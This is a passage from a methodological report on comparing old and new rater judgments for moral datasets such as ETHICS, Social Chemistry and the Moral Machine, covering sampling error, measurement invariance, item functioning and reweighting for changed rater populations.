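Asking the original raters again would help more. If the same 50 people answered both times and 14 percent switched, the margin would be about 10 points, because most of the disagreement between people would no longer affect the comparison. But this is impossible for any archive that kept no way to contact its raters.

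### Labels from small panels

Some archives provide only a majority label. If 60 percent of a population approves of an action, a random panel of five people will have a majority in favour 68 percent of the time and a majority against 32 percent of the time. Two independent panels will therefore disagree about 43 percent of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32), so relabelling many such items with new panels of five would flip nearly half the labels even if nobody's views had changed.

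A much larger new panel would lower the flip rate only to about 32 percent, because the original panel of five gave the minority view that often. The table gives the corresponding chances for other levels of approval.

| Share of the population that approves | Two five-person panels reach opposite labels | At least four of five approve | All five approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 34% | 8% |
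| 70% | 27% | 53% | 17% |
| 80% | 11% | 74% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 92% | 59% |

A count of flipped labels is hard to interpret without knowing how divided the original raters were. Where the archive has the actual votes, comparing percentages is better because it doesn't treat a move from 51 to 49 percent as a complete reversal.

### Why agreed items look less agreed the second time

Keeping only unanimous items can also make agreement appear to fall when it hasn't. When 80 percent of people approve of an action, a panel of five approves unanimously only about 33 percent of the time (last column of the table). If a dataset builder starts with 1,000 such items and keeps only the unanimous ones, about 328 remain, each with a recorded approval rate of 100 percent. A large new survey would find 80 percent approval for each, and an analyst might report that agreement had fallen by 20 points.

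This is regression to the mean. When researchers select items because a noisy measurement was extreme, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. The apparent fall is smaller if the items vary, because those with more real support are then more likely to pass the filter. With 500 items at 95 percent approval and 500 at 80 percent, about 551 would pass a test of unanimity, and their true average would be about 90 percent. Approval would still appear to have fallen by nearly 10 points.

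The effect also works in reverse. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many highly controversial posts among their Reddit dilemmas. The verdicts on some of those posts will have been more evenly split than the forum's overall opinion, so a new survey could show more agreement. The effect should be modest because each post had at least 50 verdicts.

A researcher with access to individual votes can avoid the problem by splitting them at random. For the 400 Social Chemistry rules with 50 raters each, the researcher could use 25 of each rule's answers to decide whether to include it and the other 25 as the baseline, though the baseline would be less precise. The researcher could also choose items without looking at how much the original raters agreed. Neither option is possible for ETHICS, because only the filtered labels remain.

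### Many answers from the same raters and items

Averaging over hundreds of items makes a survey far more precise, but not as precise as the number of answers suggests. In the larger kidney experiment, each repeated comparison drew about 920 answers, but these came from 52 people who mostly repeated themselves. For the contested comparison described earlier, a rough calculation from the published stability figures gives a margin of error of about 11 points on the share choosing patient A, compared with about 3 points if the answers were independent.

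Moral surveys have the same structure, because some raters are lenient about nearly everything and others are strict. The 400 Social Chemistry rules have 20,000 answers to each question from 100 raters. If a new wave of the same size asked for approval and about 70 percent approved, a calculation that ignored who gave each answer would give a margin of 0.9 points on the average change. But if raters' average approval rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, random variation in which raters are drawn for each wave contributes a margin of 2.8 points, and adding more rules would not reduce it.

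The choice of items creates a similar uncertainty. A survey contains only some of the items it could have included, and views may have changed on lying but not on noisy blenders. If the true changes vary between items with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change across 20 items has a margin of error of 4.4 points as an estimate of the change in everyday morality in general, no matter how many people answer.

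A mixed-effects model deals with both at once:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × wave + r + s + d × wave

- p is the chance that a particular rater approves of a particular item, and wave is 0 for the old answers and 1 for the new.
- a sets the overall level of approval in the old wave.
- b is the average change between waves, on the log-odds scale.
- r is the rater's general leniency.
- s is how acceptable the item was in the old wave compared with the other items.
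- d is how far the change on that item departs from the average change.

The model estimates how much r, s and d vary and widens the margin on b accordingly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong included effects for both participant and dilemma when they tested whether changes lasted. The method needs a record of which rater gave which answer, so it cannot fully correct for differences between raters in the Scruples Anecdotes, where only the totals for each story remain.

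### Testing hundreds of items

Researchers will also want to know which judgments have changed. If they test 400 items separately at the usual 5 percent level, they should expect about 20 significant results even when nothing has changed, and they could mistakenly publish these as examples of moral change.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 400 items would need a p-value below 0.000125. With 50 raters per wave and approval around 70 percent, the two waves would have to differ by about 35 percentage points to meet that threshold, so the test would miss most real changes.

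The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Chen and colleagues used when comparing their experimental groups, is less strict than Bonferroni. It aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported changes to 5 percent, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than (k / 400) × 0.05, and reports the first k items as changed. If k is 10, the tenth p-value must be no greater than 0.00125.

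### Showing that nothing much has changed

A null result can also come from having too few raters. With 50 per wave, approval could be identical in both waves, and the result would still be compatible with a change of up to 18 points in either direction.

In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that answers have changed by a meaningful amount unless there is evidence against it. Before collecting the data, the researcher chooses the smallest change that would matter, say 5 points, and then runs two tests, one to rule out a fall of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a rise of that size. If both are significant at the 5 percent level, the researcher can claim that any change is smaller than 5 points. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

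At 70 percent approval, an item needs about 455 raters per wave to support the claim, even if the two samples match exactly. To have an 80 percent chance of passing when nothing has changed, it needs about 1,440 per wave. The 20 Scruples pairs with about 1,000 extra answers each come closest, and each would have a somewhat better than even chance of passing with an equally large new sample. An item with only 50 archived answers could not pass at this threshold, however many people answered today.

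An average across many items could pass much more easily, but it supports a narrower claim. If approval rose by 15 points on half the items and fell by 15 on the other half, the average would be unchanged. The spread of d in the model above would show this, so a claim that moral judgments have stayed the same requires a limit on that spread as well as on the average.

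## Whether old and new raters are answering the same question

Collecting more answers reduces random error in the comparison, but it doesn't help if the question's meaning has changed. For example, one ETHICS story describes an unemployed man who spends his days in a library while pretending to have a job. Readers in early 2020 probably assumed that a man with an office job leaves the house every morning. Readers today may wonder why he didn't just say he worked from home, and may find the daily trip stranger or sadder than the first readers did. Even if fewer people now blame him, their view of lying to one's family may not have changed.

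Measurement invariance means that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in both waves. It lets researchers compare the scores, but it does not mean that the scores are equal (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*).

### How a changed question looks like a changed attitude

The usual way to study this is a one-factor model, which assumes that a single attitude lies behind the answers to several items. Suppose a survey describes several rude acts, and raters score each from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong). For each item:

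answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

- The attitude is how strict a rater is about rudeness in general. Nobody can observe it directly, so the researcher sets its average in the old wave to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.
- The intercept is the expected answer from a rater of average strictness.
- The loading is the number of points by which the expected answer rises for each standard deviation of strictness.
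- The error is everything else that affects the answer, including week-to-week wavering.

Suppose that shutting the door on the salesman has an intercept of 4.5 and a loading of 0.8. A rater of average strictness should rate it about 4.5, and a rater one standard deviation stricter about 5.3. Now suppose that people have come to picture a poorer and more desperate seller, so raters of any given strictness answer 0.4 points higher than before.

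| | Intercept | Average attitude | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wave | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| New wave, if only the intercept has changed | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| New wave, if only strictness has changed | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| New wave, if both have changed in opposite directions | 4.9 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The second and third rows give the same average answer. An analyst who assumes invariance would divide the 0.4 points by the loading and report that people had become stricter by half a standard deviation. With 500 raters per wave and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in their answers, the margin of error is about 0.19 points, so the difference would look statistically reliable. In the last row, people have become more lenient, but the analyst would report no change.

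### Three levels of invariance

A researcher who has several items about the same attitude can test part of this assumption at three main levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What is the same in both waves | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items reflect the same attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
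| Scalar | The loadings and the intercepts | The average attitude |

A claim that people have become stricter requires scalar invariance. Metric invariance is not enough, because the 0.4-point shift in the example leaves the loading unchanged. A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal error variances, but Leitgöb and colleagues note that it permits no further comparisons.

To run the test, the researcher fits the model to both waves with few restrictions, then makes the loadings equal across waves, then the intercepts as well, and checks each time whether the model fits noticeably worse. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. By convention, a level of invariance fails if its restrictions lower the CFI by more than about 0.01.

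Many researchers skip the test for invariance. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed studies that followed people over time and found 597 measures that needed evidence of invariance. The studies reported a test for 36 percent of them and evidence of scalar invariance for only 16 percent.

Tests of whether a scale measures the same thing over time give mixed results, even over short periods. *Short-term longitudinal associations among parent–child relationship quality, internalizing and externalizing problems* measured adolescents' belief that the world is just in three waves. The factor loadings were equivalent across waves, but requiring equal intercepts as well (scalar invariance) lowered the CFI, a measure of model fit, by 0.068, nearly seven times the usual limit. *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Intrinsic Motivation, Grade Motivation and Prosocial Behavior* also failed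 to confirm scalar invariance, and did not treat differences between the averages as evidence of change. By contrast, a moral sensitivity scale for nursing students passed invariance tests across three time points in *Professional identity as a longitudinal mediator between humanistic care and moral sensitivity*.

*Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway* is a closer model for a re-administration, although it isn't about moral judgment. The researchers asked whether a rise in reported symptoms was real or whether teenagers had begun to answer the questions differently. They compared the survey years as separate groups, and the comparative fit index (CFI) changed by less than 0.002 as they added restrictions, so this test gave no sign of changed reporting.

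The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the best-known moral questionnaire, has a poorer record. Its 30 items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners*, Han and Paruzel-Czachura compared 382 Polish prisoners with 382 people who had no convictions. The CFI was 0.760, below the required 0.900, so even configural invariance failed. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, advises against using the questionnaire to compare averages between cultures. A revised version did better in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, passing every level of invariance testing between male and female trainee teachers in Ghana. None of these studies compared waves of data collection, but the same mathematics applies when the two groups are old and new raters.

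### Finding the items that have changed

An item shows differential item functioning, a failure of invariance in that item, when people from different waves with the same underlying attitude have different chances of giving a certain answer. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes this from a difference in the attitude itself, which can change the answers to every item even if the items work as before.

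A simple test uses logistic regression. Suppose raters in both waves say whether each of eleven acts is wrong. To test the salesman item, the researcher counts how many of the other ten acts each rater condemned, and uses that count as a stand-in for strictness:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = k + m × count + u × wave + v × count × wave

Here p is the chance that a rater condemns shutting the door, and wave is 0 for old raters and 1 for new ones. If u and v are both zero, old and new raters with the same count are equally likely to condemn it. If the odds of condemning it are twice as high in the new wave at every count, u is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and v is zero. Among raters who condemned six of the other acts, for example, the share condemning this one might rise from 60 to 75 percent, which doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3. If only strict raters had changed their answers, v would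 not be zero.

A flagged item may still be a good question. People may have come to disapprove more of shutting doors on salesmen without changing their views on other rude acts. That is the kind of drift a re-administration is meant to detect, but the model includes only one general attitude, so it treats any change specific to one item as a change in how that item works. The test shows which items have moved relative to the rest, but to find out why, researchers have to read the items and ask raters how they understood them.

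### The trouble with anchors

The count is a fair stand-in for strictness only if the other ten items still work as before. More generally, a researcher needs anchor items, which are assumed to work identically in both waves, to put the two sets of answers on one scale.

Wallin and Huang give a five-item example, with shifts in log-odds, of what happens when the anchor is wrong. Here, the fifth item could be the one about the salesman.

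| | Truth | If item 5 is the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Shift in item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Shift in item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in average attitude | 0 | +0.8 |

Raters have not actually become stricter, but two of the items have changed. Using item 5 as the anchor makes it look as though raters have become much stricter and the three unchanged items have changed. Both columns predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is right.

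Choosing items as anchors because their percentages have stayed the same assumes that strictness has not changed. If strictness had risen by 0.8 and item 5 had shifted by −0.8, the two changes would cancel and the answers to item 5 would stay the same. Using item 5 as an anchor would then hide the rise in strictness and make the other four items look faulty.

Purification procedures search for anchors automatically. They start with a provisional set, drop any items that the test flags, and repeat until the set stops changing. But each round of testing depends on the current anchors, and *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that the starting set can affect the result and that nothing guarantees the remaining items are valid anchors.

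Another approach is to assume that most items have not changed and choose the change in attitude that minimizes the total size of the item shifts. If all the loadings are equal, this means taking the median shift as zero. In the example the median is zero, so the method gives the right answer. But if the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the result would be a rise of 0.6 in strictness that never happened. If every item had shifted by the same amount, the data would look exactly like a change in attitude. The Norwegian test has the same limit, since it could not have detected a uniform rise in teenagers' readiness to report symptoms.

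This is a serious problem for the moral datasets, because a pandemic or a new way of talking about relationships could shift answers to many items in the same direction. The most defensible approach is to choose anchors based on their content before collecting any new answers. For example, answers about whether to punch a friend who stole from you probably depend less on the year than answers about whether to open the door to a stranger. The researcher should then repeat the analysis with different anchors and report how much the estimated change in attitude varies.

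### Working with partial invariance

If some items fail the test, the comparison may still be possible. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets those items have different loadings or intercepts in each wave and relies on the rest. Leitgöb and colleagues report the usual rule that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough, though some studies have found that they are not.

*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* used this method with two waves of a values questionnaire. One item, which describes a woman to whom having a good time is important, no longer had the same relationship to the value it was meant to measure. The researchers let that item vary between waves and kept the others fixed. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) also fits a model that forces every item to be invariant. The difference between the two models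 shows how much wrongly assuming full invariance would have changed the results.

The alignment method compares groups without requiring the researcher to name anchor items. It lets every item differ between groups, then estimates the group averages that leave most items nearly equal and a few clearly different. Han and Paruzel-Czachura used it on the prisoners' answers, one foundation at a time. Prisoners scored lower on care and fairness and higher on loyalty, authority and purity, as they had in an earlier study of the same data.

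This agreement is reassuring, but alignment has limits. It fits the data no better than the configural model it starts from, so it could not repair the failure of the five-part model. Analysing each foundation separately avoids that problem without solving it. The loyalty results also missed one of the study's own benchmarks, reaching 92 percent when 95 was required. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) adds that alignment does not directly estimate how far each item has shifted, and that it tends to need a larger share of unchanged items than the method the paper proposes. If most items in a moral survey have shifted over time, alignment may fail for the same reason the median did.

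### How moral items age

Some items contain obviously dated details. Self-driving cars were hypothetical to nearly everyone who visited the Moral Machine in 2017. A rater who now lives in a city with driverless taxis may think of a particular company and its record, and be less willing to accept that the brakes have simply failed.

The words in an item can also change meaning. *Twentieth century morality* tracked moral vocabulary from 1900 to 2007 and found that the use of words about harm rose steeply from about 1980. This does not prove that the words now mean something milder, but if people now call less serious conduct "abusive", a rule about how to treat an abusive parent covers more parents than it used to. Raters could then judge the rule differently without having changed their minds about any particular parent.

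The pandemic complicates Social Chemistry because the answers to its 400 heavily judged rules were collected both before and after the outbreak began. A rule about visiting a sick relative could have meant different things to the first and last raters, so the archived answers may not be consistent with each other. More general moral principles may be less sensitive to the pandemic. In *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) gave the same 237 Mechanical Turk workers questions about moral foundations before and after the pandemic arrived, and found no systematic change. However, most of those questions concerned broad considerations, such as whether someone was cruel, which few people would need to imagine a particular year to answer.

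Researchers can also change a question when they rebuild it. The options for Social Chemistry's question about how many people would agree with a rule jumped from "about 50 percent" to "about 75–90 percent". A rater who thought that 60 percent would agree probably chose 50. If a new survey used a slider, the same rater could answer 60, and the average would rise with no change in belief. Differences in wording or format may also have affected comparisons in other fields. In *Dynamic interplay of developing internalising and externalising mental health from early childhood*, a scale of conduct problems failed part of the invariance test at age four, probably because the items were worded differently at that age. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* reached only configural invariance across three countries, and its researchers give the mix of online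 and paper forms as one possible reason.

A Reddit verdict changes more than most questions do when it becomes a survey item. The forum's tags use the word "asshole", which is partly a comment on character, while a survey would more likely ask who was in the wrong. Someone might think a man was within his rights to shut the door on a visitor and still call him an asshole for doing it. Commenters who couldn't decide could also scroll past, but survey participants usually have to pick an answer.

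### Why the archives rarely allow a test

All of these tests need several items that reflect one attitude, and raters who answered more than one of them. A single yes-or-no item gives only one percentage per wave. If condemnation falls from 80 to 72 percent, people may have become more lenient, or the act may now sound less serious to equally strict people, and the researcher cannot tell which from the data.

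Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a way to test a single item for differences between groups, which he says was previously impossible. His method estimates an average and a spread for each group, and penalises differences between groups so that only strong ones remain. When he applied it to a question about happiness asked in many countries, Indonesia stood out. Padgett says Indonesians may be happier or may tend to give higher answers to such questions, and a single item cannot show which. The method can therefore find a difference between old and new raters but cannot explain it, and he recommends using several items where possible.

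Even a questionnaire with many items can have this problem. Three of the nine versions Vartanova and colleagues used had only one item per foundation, so nobody could test those versions for invariance.

Checking whether two dilemmas reflect the same attitude requires people who judged both, and most of the moral datasets are less suited to this. ETHICS and the Scruples Anecdotes lack records of who gave which answer. Where such records do exist, too few people may have judged the same pair. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 2,159 people each judged two of 135 Reddit dilemmas. Those dilemmas form 9,045 possible pairs, so for at least three quarters of the pairs nobody judged both.

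The 400 Social Chemistry rules are the main exception. Each of the 100 raters answered every question for an average of 200 rules, so the sets of rules they rated overlap substantially, though 100 people are too few to estimate many loadings and intercepts precisely. A new survey could give all its raters a common block of items, but this would only show how the items relate to one another today.

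Some researchers don't test whether old and new raters understand a question the same way, and simply study the answers to each question in their own right. *Global directions of change in moral norms* follows 18 moral items from one pair of international survey programmes and 15 from another, including whether divorce can be justified. This approach is reasonable for a short, direct question about a familiar subject, but riskier for a 300-word story about a family quarrel, where raters have to imagine much of the situation.

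### Substitutes for a formal test

The simplest precaution is to rebuild the original interface with the same instructions, answer options and order of questions. If the researcher also wants a modern version, for instance to suit phones, they should randomly assign some of the new raters to the old form to measure the effect of the redesign. Even with an identical form, new raters may interpret the wording differently than the original raters did.

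A randomised paraphrase arm addresses that second problem. New raters are randomly assigned to read either the item's original wording or a paraphrase meant to restore the meaning it had for the first raters. For the library story, the paraphrase might say that the job the man invented required him to be in an office every day. Because assignment is random, the two groups should have the same attitudes on average, so any difference in their ratings beyond sampling error comes from the wording.

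Suppose 90 percent of a large original sample blamed the man, although the real archive records only a label. Today 72 percent blame him when they read the original wording, and 80 percent when they read the paraphrase. Blame appears to have fallen 18 points under the original wording, but 8 of those points disappear once raters know that he had to leave the house. With 500 raters in each arm, the margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 5 points.

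The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of drift only if the paraphrase really does recover the old meaning, which nobody can check directly. Similar results from the two wordings would not settle the matter either, because some changes affect both. If unemployment carries less shame than it did, no mention of an office will bring the shame back. (Paraphrases also help to detect whether a language model has memorised an item, which is a separate use.)

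Paraphrasing many items can show how much wording alone affects answers. If rewordings meant to preserve the meaning typically move answers by 5 points, a 5-point difference between waves is weak evidence of drift on any one item. A presentation listed in ACSPRI's *RC33 Eighth International Conference on Social Science Methodology* made a rough version of this comparison for one moral question. It compared a survey about the wrongness of "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex" with others about whether homosexuality was justifiable. The surveys took place at similar times in the same countries, but different people answered them, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

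Researchers can also ask raters how they understood an item. Leitgöb and colleagues describe web probing, in which an online survey asks a question and then an open-ended follow-up about the answer. After judging the salesman story, raters could describe the caller they pictured, or say what extra fact would have changed their verdict. These questions should come after the rating so they don't influence it. The answers will reveal misunderstandings and can show whether raters who pictured a struggling young seller were harsher than those who pictured a pushy one.

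Nobody put such questions to the original raters. For the Reddit items, though, many commenters explained their verdicts in the old threads, which may show what they had in mind. A researcher could code a sample of old comments and new explanations under the same headings, without telling the coders which were which. If the old commenters mostly mention wasted time and the new raters mostly mention safety, the two groups are probably not judging the same situation. But the commenters wrote for an audience, so their reasons may not be typical of everyone who read the post.

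### Does ETHICS measure what it names?

Even if a question works the same way for old and new raters, it may not measure what its builders intended. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the three parts of ETHICS named after moral theories have this problem.

Their main objection is that the items do not distinguish between the theories. The deontology items test whether someone can follow rules and recognise duties, but rule utilitarians also believe in rules, choosing those with the best consequences. The theories disagree about what justifies a rule, which the items do not test. The virtue items test whether someone can match a character trait to behaviour, but every major theory has room for character traits. Virtue ethics differs in treating virtue as basic, while the other theories explain it by consequences or duties. The utilitarianism items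 are all about pleasantness, and many utilitarians reject the view that only pleasure and pain matter.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, also relabelled 100 random items from each of the three parts. They disagreed with the original label on 19 percent of the utilitarianism pairs. They judged that 17 percent of the utilitarianism pairs and 8 percent of the deontology items needed more context. A further 18 percent of the deontology items required no ethical reasoning, only knowledge of what is physically impossible.

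The conceptual objection is convincing, but the relabelling is weaker evidence. With 100 items, the 19 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. It is also unclear whether philosophers are better than crowd workers at saying what a typical American would find pleasant, which was the original task. The objections do not cover the commonsense morality items.

Someone planning a re-administration might reply that none of this matters, because even a poor test of deontology could register a change in how people answer its items. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high can still show weight loss.

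The reply is right that if 95 percent of people once thought a certain excuse was reasonable and 70 percent think so now, the answers have changed, whatever heading the item appears under. But the researcher could not conclude that people had become less deontological, because the items never measured how deontological people are.

The comparison with the scale also depends on the error staying the same, and some of the flaws in ETHICS probably change over time. When an item lacks context, raters fill in whatever seems normal to them, which changes over the years. Answers to items that require only physical knowledge, by contrast, are likely to stay the same even if moral views change. If the answers to 18 percent of the deontology items cannot change, an average change of 10 points on the others will appear as about 8 across the whole set. Even if moral views had not changed, a careful new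 panel would reverse wrong labels, and these corrections would look like changes of opinion.

A researcher can reduce these problems by screening the items before collecting new answers. Screeners should remove items that depend only on physical facts and mark those that need more context, which can then go into the paraphrase arm. The researcher should describe the results in terms of the judgments in the items, such as whether an excuse is reasonable, without naming the moral theories.

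## Changes in who the raters are

Different people can answer a question differently even if its meaning hasn't changed since 2020. None of the old moral datasets used a probability sample, in which every member of a population has a known chance of selection, as when researchers draw home addresses at random. All the raters volunteered in one way or another, and the people in a new sample will have their own reasons for taking part.

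### How the original raters came to take part

Mechanical Turk workers choose tasks from a list that shows what each one involves, how long it takes and what it pays. For Social Chemistry, Forbes and colleagues also required workers to get through training. Galarnyk and colleagues report that, of the 100 workers who judged the 400 heavily rated rules, 56 were women, 62 had a bachelor's degree and 64 were under 40. None were 70 or older. Two were Black, and two more were both Black and white.

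A verdict on Reddit came from someone who used the forum, opened that thread and cared enough to comment. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) put the forum's membership at 17 million in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*. They found 33,421 posts in which the posters gave their age and gender. About 65 percent of these posters were women, and nearly half were aged 19 to 26. But these figures describe the people who asked for verdicts, and the commenters who gave them may be quite different.

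Visitors to the Moral Machine followed a link to a website about self-driving cars, without pay, and could leave whenever they liked.

A new survey on Prolific would again draw on people who pick paid studies from a list, but they would differ from the workers on Mechanical Turk. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) compared roughly 100 workers from each site. Those on Mechanical Turk were younger, with an average age of 33 compared with 37, and about half had a bachelor's degree, compared with 35 percent on Prolific. About 70 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers also said they worked on the site full time, compared with around half on Prolific. A researcher can set quotas for traits like age and education, but few would think to set one for working on the site full time. A probability sample would differ even more, because it would include people who have never done a paid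 task online.

### Mechanical Turk since 2019

Recruiting on Mechanical Turk again would not bring back the same pool of raters. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the site had at least 250,000 workers worldwide and found that a large majority of its US workers were new each year.

The quality of the answers has changed too. In 2018, researchers began to notice many nonsensical responses. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the problem to people outside the US who disguised their location to take studies meant for Americans. In a sample recruited for the paper with the usual filters, 72 percent passed all the attention checks, compared with 80 to 90 percent in earlier studies. The paper concludes that recruitment rules from before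 2018 no longer produce a comparable sample.

ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry were built after problems with crowdworker data quality began, but their creators screened workers much more thoroughly than the usual filters do. Skipping that screening could noticeably lower agreement in a new survey. Suppose 95 percent of careful raters agree with an ETHICS label. If 5 percent of the sample clicks at random, measured agreement will be about 93 percent, and if 20 percent does, it will fall to 86 percent.

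*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blogger promoted Prolific in July 2021 to an audience of mostly young women, which distorted the site's participant pool. Descriptions of these sites go out of date quickly. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, which re-examined MTurk in 2024, warns that conclusions only a few years old may no longer hold.

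### The same opinions in a different mixture

Suppose that in both waves, 60 percent of raters under 35 and 40 percent of older raters approve of an action, but the new sample has fewer young people.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval within the group, both waves | 60% | 40% | |
| Share of raters, old wave | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of raters, new wave | 30% | 70% | 46% |

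Total approval falls by four points although neither age group has changed its view. Post-stratification corrects for this by replacing each group's share of the sample with its share of a chosen target population:

estimate = Σ W(g) × p(g)

Here W(g) is group g's share of the target population, and p(g) is the approval rate among raters from that group. If half the target population is under 35, the estimate for each wave is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 percent, so the change is zero. If 30 percent is under 35, both estimates are 46 percent and the change is still zero.

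With the first target, each younger rater in the new wave counts as 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67 people, and each older rater as about 0.71. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so a thousand raters weighted this way provide about as much information as 840 whose ages already match the target.

The choice of target matters more if the groups have changed by different amounts. If approval rose from 60 to 70 percent among under-35s and stayed at 40 percent among older people, total approval would rise by 5 points in the first population and by 3 in the second.

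The target population may also have aged. If under-35s really had dropped from half of a country's adults to 30 percent, the fall to 46 percent would be a genuine change in national opinion, and weighting both waves to the same ages would remove it. A researcher can report two results, one with each wave weighted to that year's population and one with the age mixture held fixed.

### Groups with only a few raters

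Age is rarely the only difference worth correcting. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and four regions make 96 groups. A sample of 500 would average about five raters per group, and some groups would have none.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this by using a model to estimate approval in each group before applying the weights:

log( p(g) / (1 − p(g)) ) = a + age effect + sex effect + education effect + region effect + effect specific to group g

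The model treats effects of the same kind, such as those of the four regions, as varying around a common average. It pulls an estimate more strongly towards that average when the estimate is based on fewer raters. As a simplified example, suppose all four raters in a group approve, while the answers of people who share some of their traits suggest an approval rate of 55 percent. If the model gives that prediction as much weight as 16 raters, its estimate for the group is (4 × 100 + 16 × 55) / 20 = 64 percent. If the group had 400 raters who all approved, the estimate would be about 98 percent.

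To compare two waves, the researcher adds a term for the wave and lets the other effects differ between waves. Otherwise the estimated change would have to be the same for young and old people on the log-odds scale.

### What weighting cannot repair

Post-stratification requires the demographics of both waves, and ETHICS and the Scruples Anecdotes have none. A researcher can still estimate how much of a change in approval could come from a different mix of raters. Suppose a new survey finds that approval is 20 points higher among under-35s than among older people, and that 30 percent of the new raters are under 35. If between 50 and 90 percent of the original Reddit commenters were under 35, and the two age groups differed by the same 20 points then, the change in ages would lower approval by 4 to 12 points. An observed fall of 3 points could therefore hide a rise in approval within the age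 groups, while a fall of 20 would need another explanation as well.

Weighting also cannot represent a group with no raters. The 400 Social Chemistry rules have no answers from anyone aged 70 or over, so a model could only estimate their views from those of younger people. Weighting very small groups is nearly as bad. If 12 percent of a target population were Black and the archive had two Black raters, each would represent 6 percent of the population, even if their views were unusual.

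A more basic limit is that the method assumes raters answer as other members of their group would. People of the same age, sex and education can have different reasons for joining a platform, and those reasons may be related to how they answer moral questions.

Hauser and colleagues found that responses to a trolley dilemma differed depending on which Mechanical Turk workers they recruited. CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit on Mechanical Turk, has sorted workers into an approved list and a blocked list according to the quality of their answers. The researchers, several of whom work for the company, recruited about 300 people from each list and another 300 with the usual filters. Each participant read a dilemma in which they could save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. Some would have to pull a lever and others would have to push a bystander. Among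 approved workers, the share willing to act was 62 percentage points higher for the lever than for the push. The difference was 43 points in the sample recruited with the usual filters and 21 in the blocked group.

The approved workers and ordinary Mechanical Turk workers have similar demographics. For example, 34 percent of the approved workers and 38 percent of the ordinary workers have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 46 and 45 percent are Democrats. Weighting by such traits would therefore do little to close the 19-point gap between 62 and 43, although that gap has a margin of error of about 13 points.

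Inattention probably explains much of that result, since random clicking makes the two versions of the dilemma look more alike. But Cohen and colleagues also found personality differences when they gave the same tests to 1,758 people on six platforms in spring and summer 2021. At age 48, and after adjusting for education, Prolific participants scored 0.28 points lower on conscientiousness than Mechanical Turk participants and 0.27 points higher on neuroticism, on a five-point scale. The study did not include moral dilemmas, but more and less conscientious people probably sometimes disagree about a broken promise.

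### Moral Machine choices from two groups of people

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, by Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, shows how much moral answers can differ between two groups of raters within a short time. To test patterns they had found in the Moral Machine's website data, the researchers recruited 2,086 Mechanical Turk workers and paid them $0.50 each. They built the dilemmas with the Moral Machine's design tool but presented them in separate survey software. Each worker judged 28 dilemmas, compared with 13 in a website session. Five of the 28 were attention checks in which one option killed everybody, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose that option more than once.

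In one experiment, a self-driving car had to hit either a human or a dog. The table shows the percentage of choices that saved the human. Each figure for the new workers comes from 326 choices, and each figure for the website from at least 1,500.

| Car is heading for | Human is crossing | Criminal saved, new workers | Criminal saved, website | Ordinary man saved, new workers | Ordinary man saved, website |
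|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human | Legally | 65 | 50 | 89 | 81 |
| The human | With no signal | 68 | 44 | 85 | 79 |
| The human | Illegally | 63 | 37 | 81 | 66 |
| The dog | Legally | 78 | 56 | 91 | 85 |
| The dog | With no signal | 71 | 52 | 89 | 83 |
| The dog | Illegally | 69 | 43 | 83 | 69 |

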